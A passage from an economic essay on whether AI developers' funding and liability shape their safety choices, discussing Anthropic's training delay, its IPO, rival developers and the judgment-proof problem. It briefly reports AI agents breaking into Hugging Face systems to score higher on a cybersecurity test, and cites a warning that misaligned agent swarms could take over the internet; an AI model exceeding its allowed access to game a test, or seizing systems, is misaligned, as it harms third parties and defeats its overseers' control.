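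Some people doubt that the delay had much effect. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, in which it could refine recent models. Another replied that moving researchers away from building models is a sacrifice in any case. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

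Lifland expects more from a separate experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. If Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two months. These waits are harder to finance than the training delay, because the company must keep paying for the research while they slow it down.

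Investors did not punish the delay. The shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The whole rise can't be a reward for caution. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its prospectus, very probably the same one, and rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend. The shares also move a lot for other reasons. They fell more than 10% on their second day of trading as a wider sell-off in AI stocks spread (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). If the valuation of about $1.4tn reported in early December is right, the whole gain disappeared within days.

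The listing itself is better evidence. Investors who read the prospectus could see that Anthropic had delayed a training run for security reasons, and they still ordered far more shares than were on offer. A short delay evidently didn't stop Anthropic from raising equity, at least while its revenue was growing quickly.

### Evidence from other developers and decisions

Little evidence links AI developers' funding to their safety choices. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how the mix of debt and equity affects testing, release dates or safety budgets. The effect would be hard to isolate because there are only a few frontier developers, and they differ in much more than their financing.

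A rough comparison provides no evidence that secure funding makes developers careful. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded developers' safety practices and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both Meta and xAI a D. Google and Meta could pay for their models out of advertising profits, yet both scored below OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars. xAI, which had just borrowed $5bn at high rates, got the same grade as Meta. The grades depend partly on what companies choose to publish, so they measure openness as well as safety.

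OpenAI has also paused training, at a time when its finances were weaker than Anthropic's are now. In July 2026 its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was burning cash quickly at the time, and its revenue still grew by nearly half that quarter. But a company has little choice about pausing after a serious security failure, so this pause is weaker evidence of financial room to slow down than a voluntary delay would be.

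Anthropic made a more expensive choice in April 2026, when it kept a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic was still a private company and had made an operating loss in the first quarter. A month later, investors paid more than twice February's share price. They presumably did so mainly because sales of its other models were growing, and that growth would have let Anthropic afford some restraint.

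Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, cites such cases as part of a pattern, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

Competition may affect safety decisions more than financing does. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer that stops alone can lose its customers even if it has no debt and plenty of cash. The cash would help it survive longer but wouldn't bring the customers back. Each developer might prefer that all of them slowed down, yet gain by continuing regardless of what the others do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable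 pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Harms larger than the company

Equity also does not solve a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can lose no more than it has, so if it might cause more harm than that, the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and a precaution that costs 20 would cut the chance to 5%. The precaution saves the world 50 on average, so the developer ought to take it. But if the company is worth only 100, it can lose only 100, and the precaution saves it 5 on average. The company would need to be worth more than 400 for the precaution to pay for itself.

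Debt further weakens shareholders' incentive to pay for safety. Suppose a company is worth 1,000, and a precaution costing 20 would cut the chance of losing all of that value by five percentage points. If the company has no debt, the precaution saves its shareholders 50 on average, so they pay for it. If the company owes 700, the shareholders have only 300 to lose. The precaution then saves them only 15 on average, so they decline to pay for it, although the company and the danger are the same.

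Companies respond to limits on their liability. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) studied a 1998 Supreme Court ruling that protected some American parent companies from the costs of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to avoid clean-up costs through bankruptcy. About 5% of producers left the market at once, mainly small ones that tended to have poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply.

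Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any one insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That is plausible, since the broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at a little over $700bn in 2025, and they need most of it for hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for a much smaller loss, a $1.5bn copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has made some uncapped promises to compensate others for their losses.

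A large equity cushion does give a developer more reason to prevent accidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Anthropic's shareholders have about $1.5tn at stake at the listing price, so they could bear a loss of that size. A start-up worth $5bn would have much less reason to prevent such an incident.

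But the cushion works better as a deterrent than as compensation for victims. After a catastrophe, most of the $1.5tn would vanish as customers left, and victims would have to share what remained with suppliers. Suppose a failed developer had $250bn left, and faced claims of $300bn from victims and $200bn from suppliers for rejected computing contracts. If all the claims ranked equally, victims would receive $150bn. Without the suppliers' claims, they would receive the full $250bn.

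The equity cushion also depends on Anthropic's share price, which reflects investors' hope that it will build more capable models quickly. Shareholders would lose a great deal if a model caused a disaster or if the company fell behind its rivals. Falling behind is much more likely in any given year, and a company can avoid liability for harm if victims can't prove that it was careless or that its model caused the harm. A high valuation therefore doesn't reliably make a company more cautious.

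No amount of equity would be enough to cover the worst harms. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and nobody could sue after human extinction. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. That is expected, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it means the filing mentions harm to others mainly where that harm could cost the company money.

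Governments usually respond to the judgment-proof problem by requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital, or by regulating the dangerous activity directly. Insurance could cover moderate harms, and insurers might require better safeguards as a condition of cover, but Anthropic's warning suggests that they couldn't cover a catastrophe. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough, because developers' incentives differ from everyone else's.
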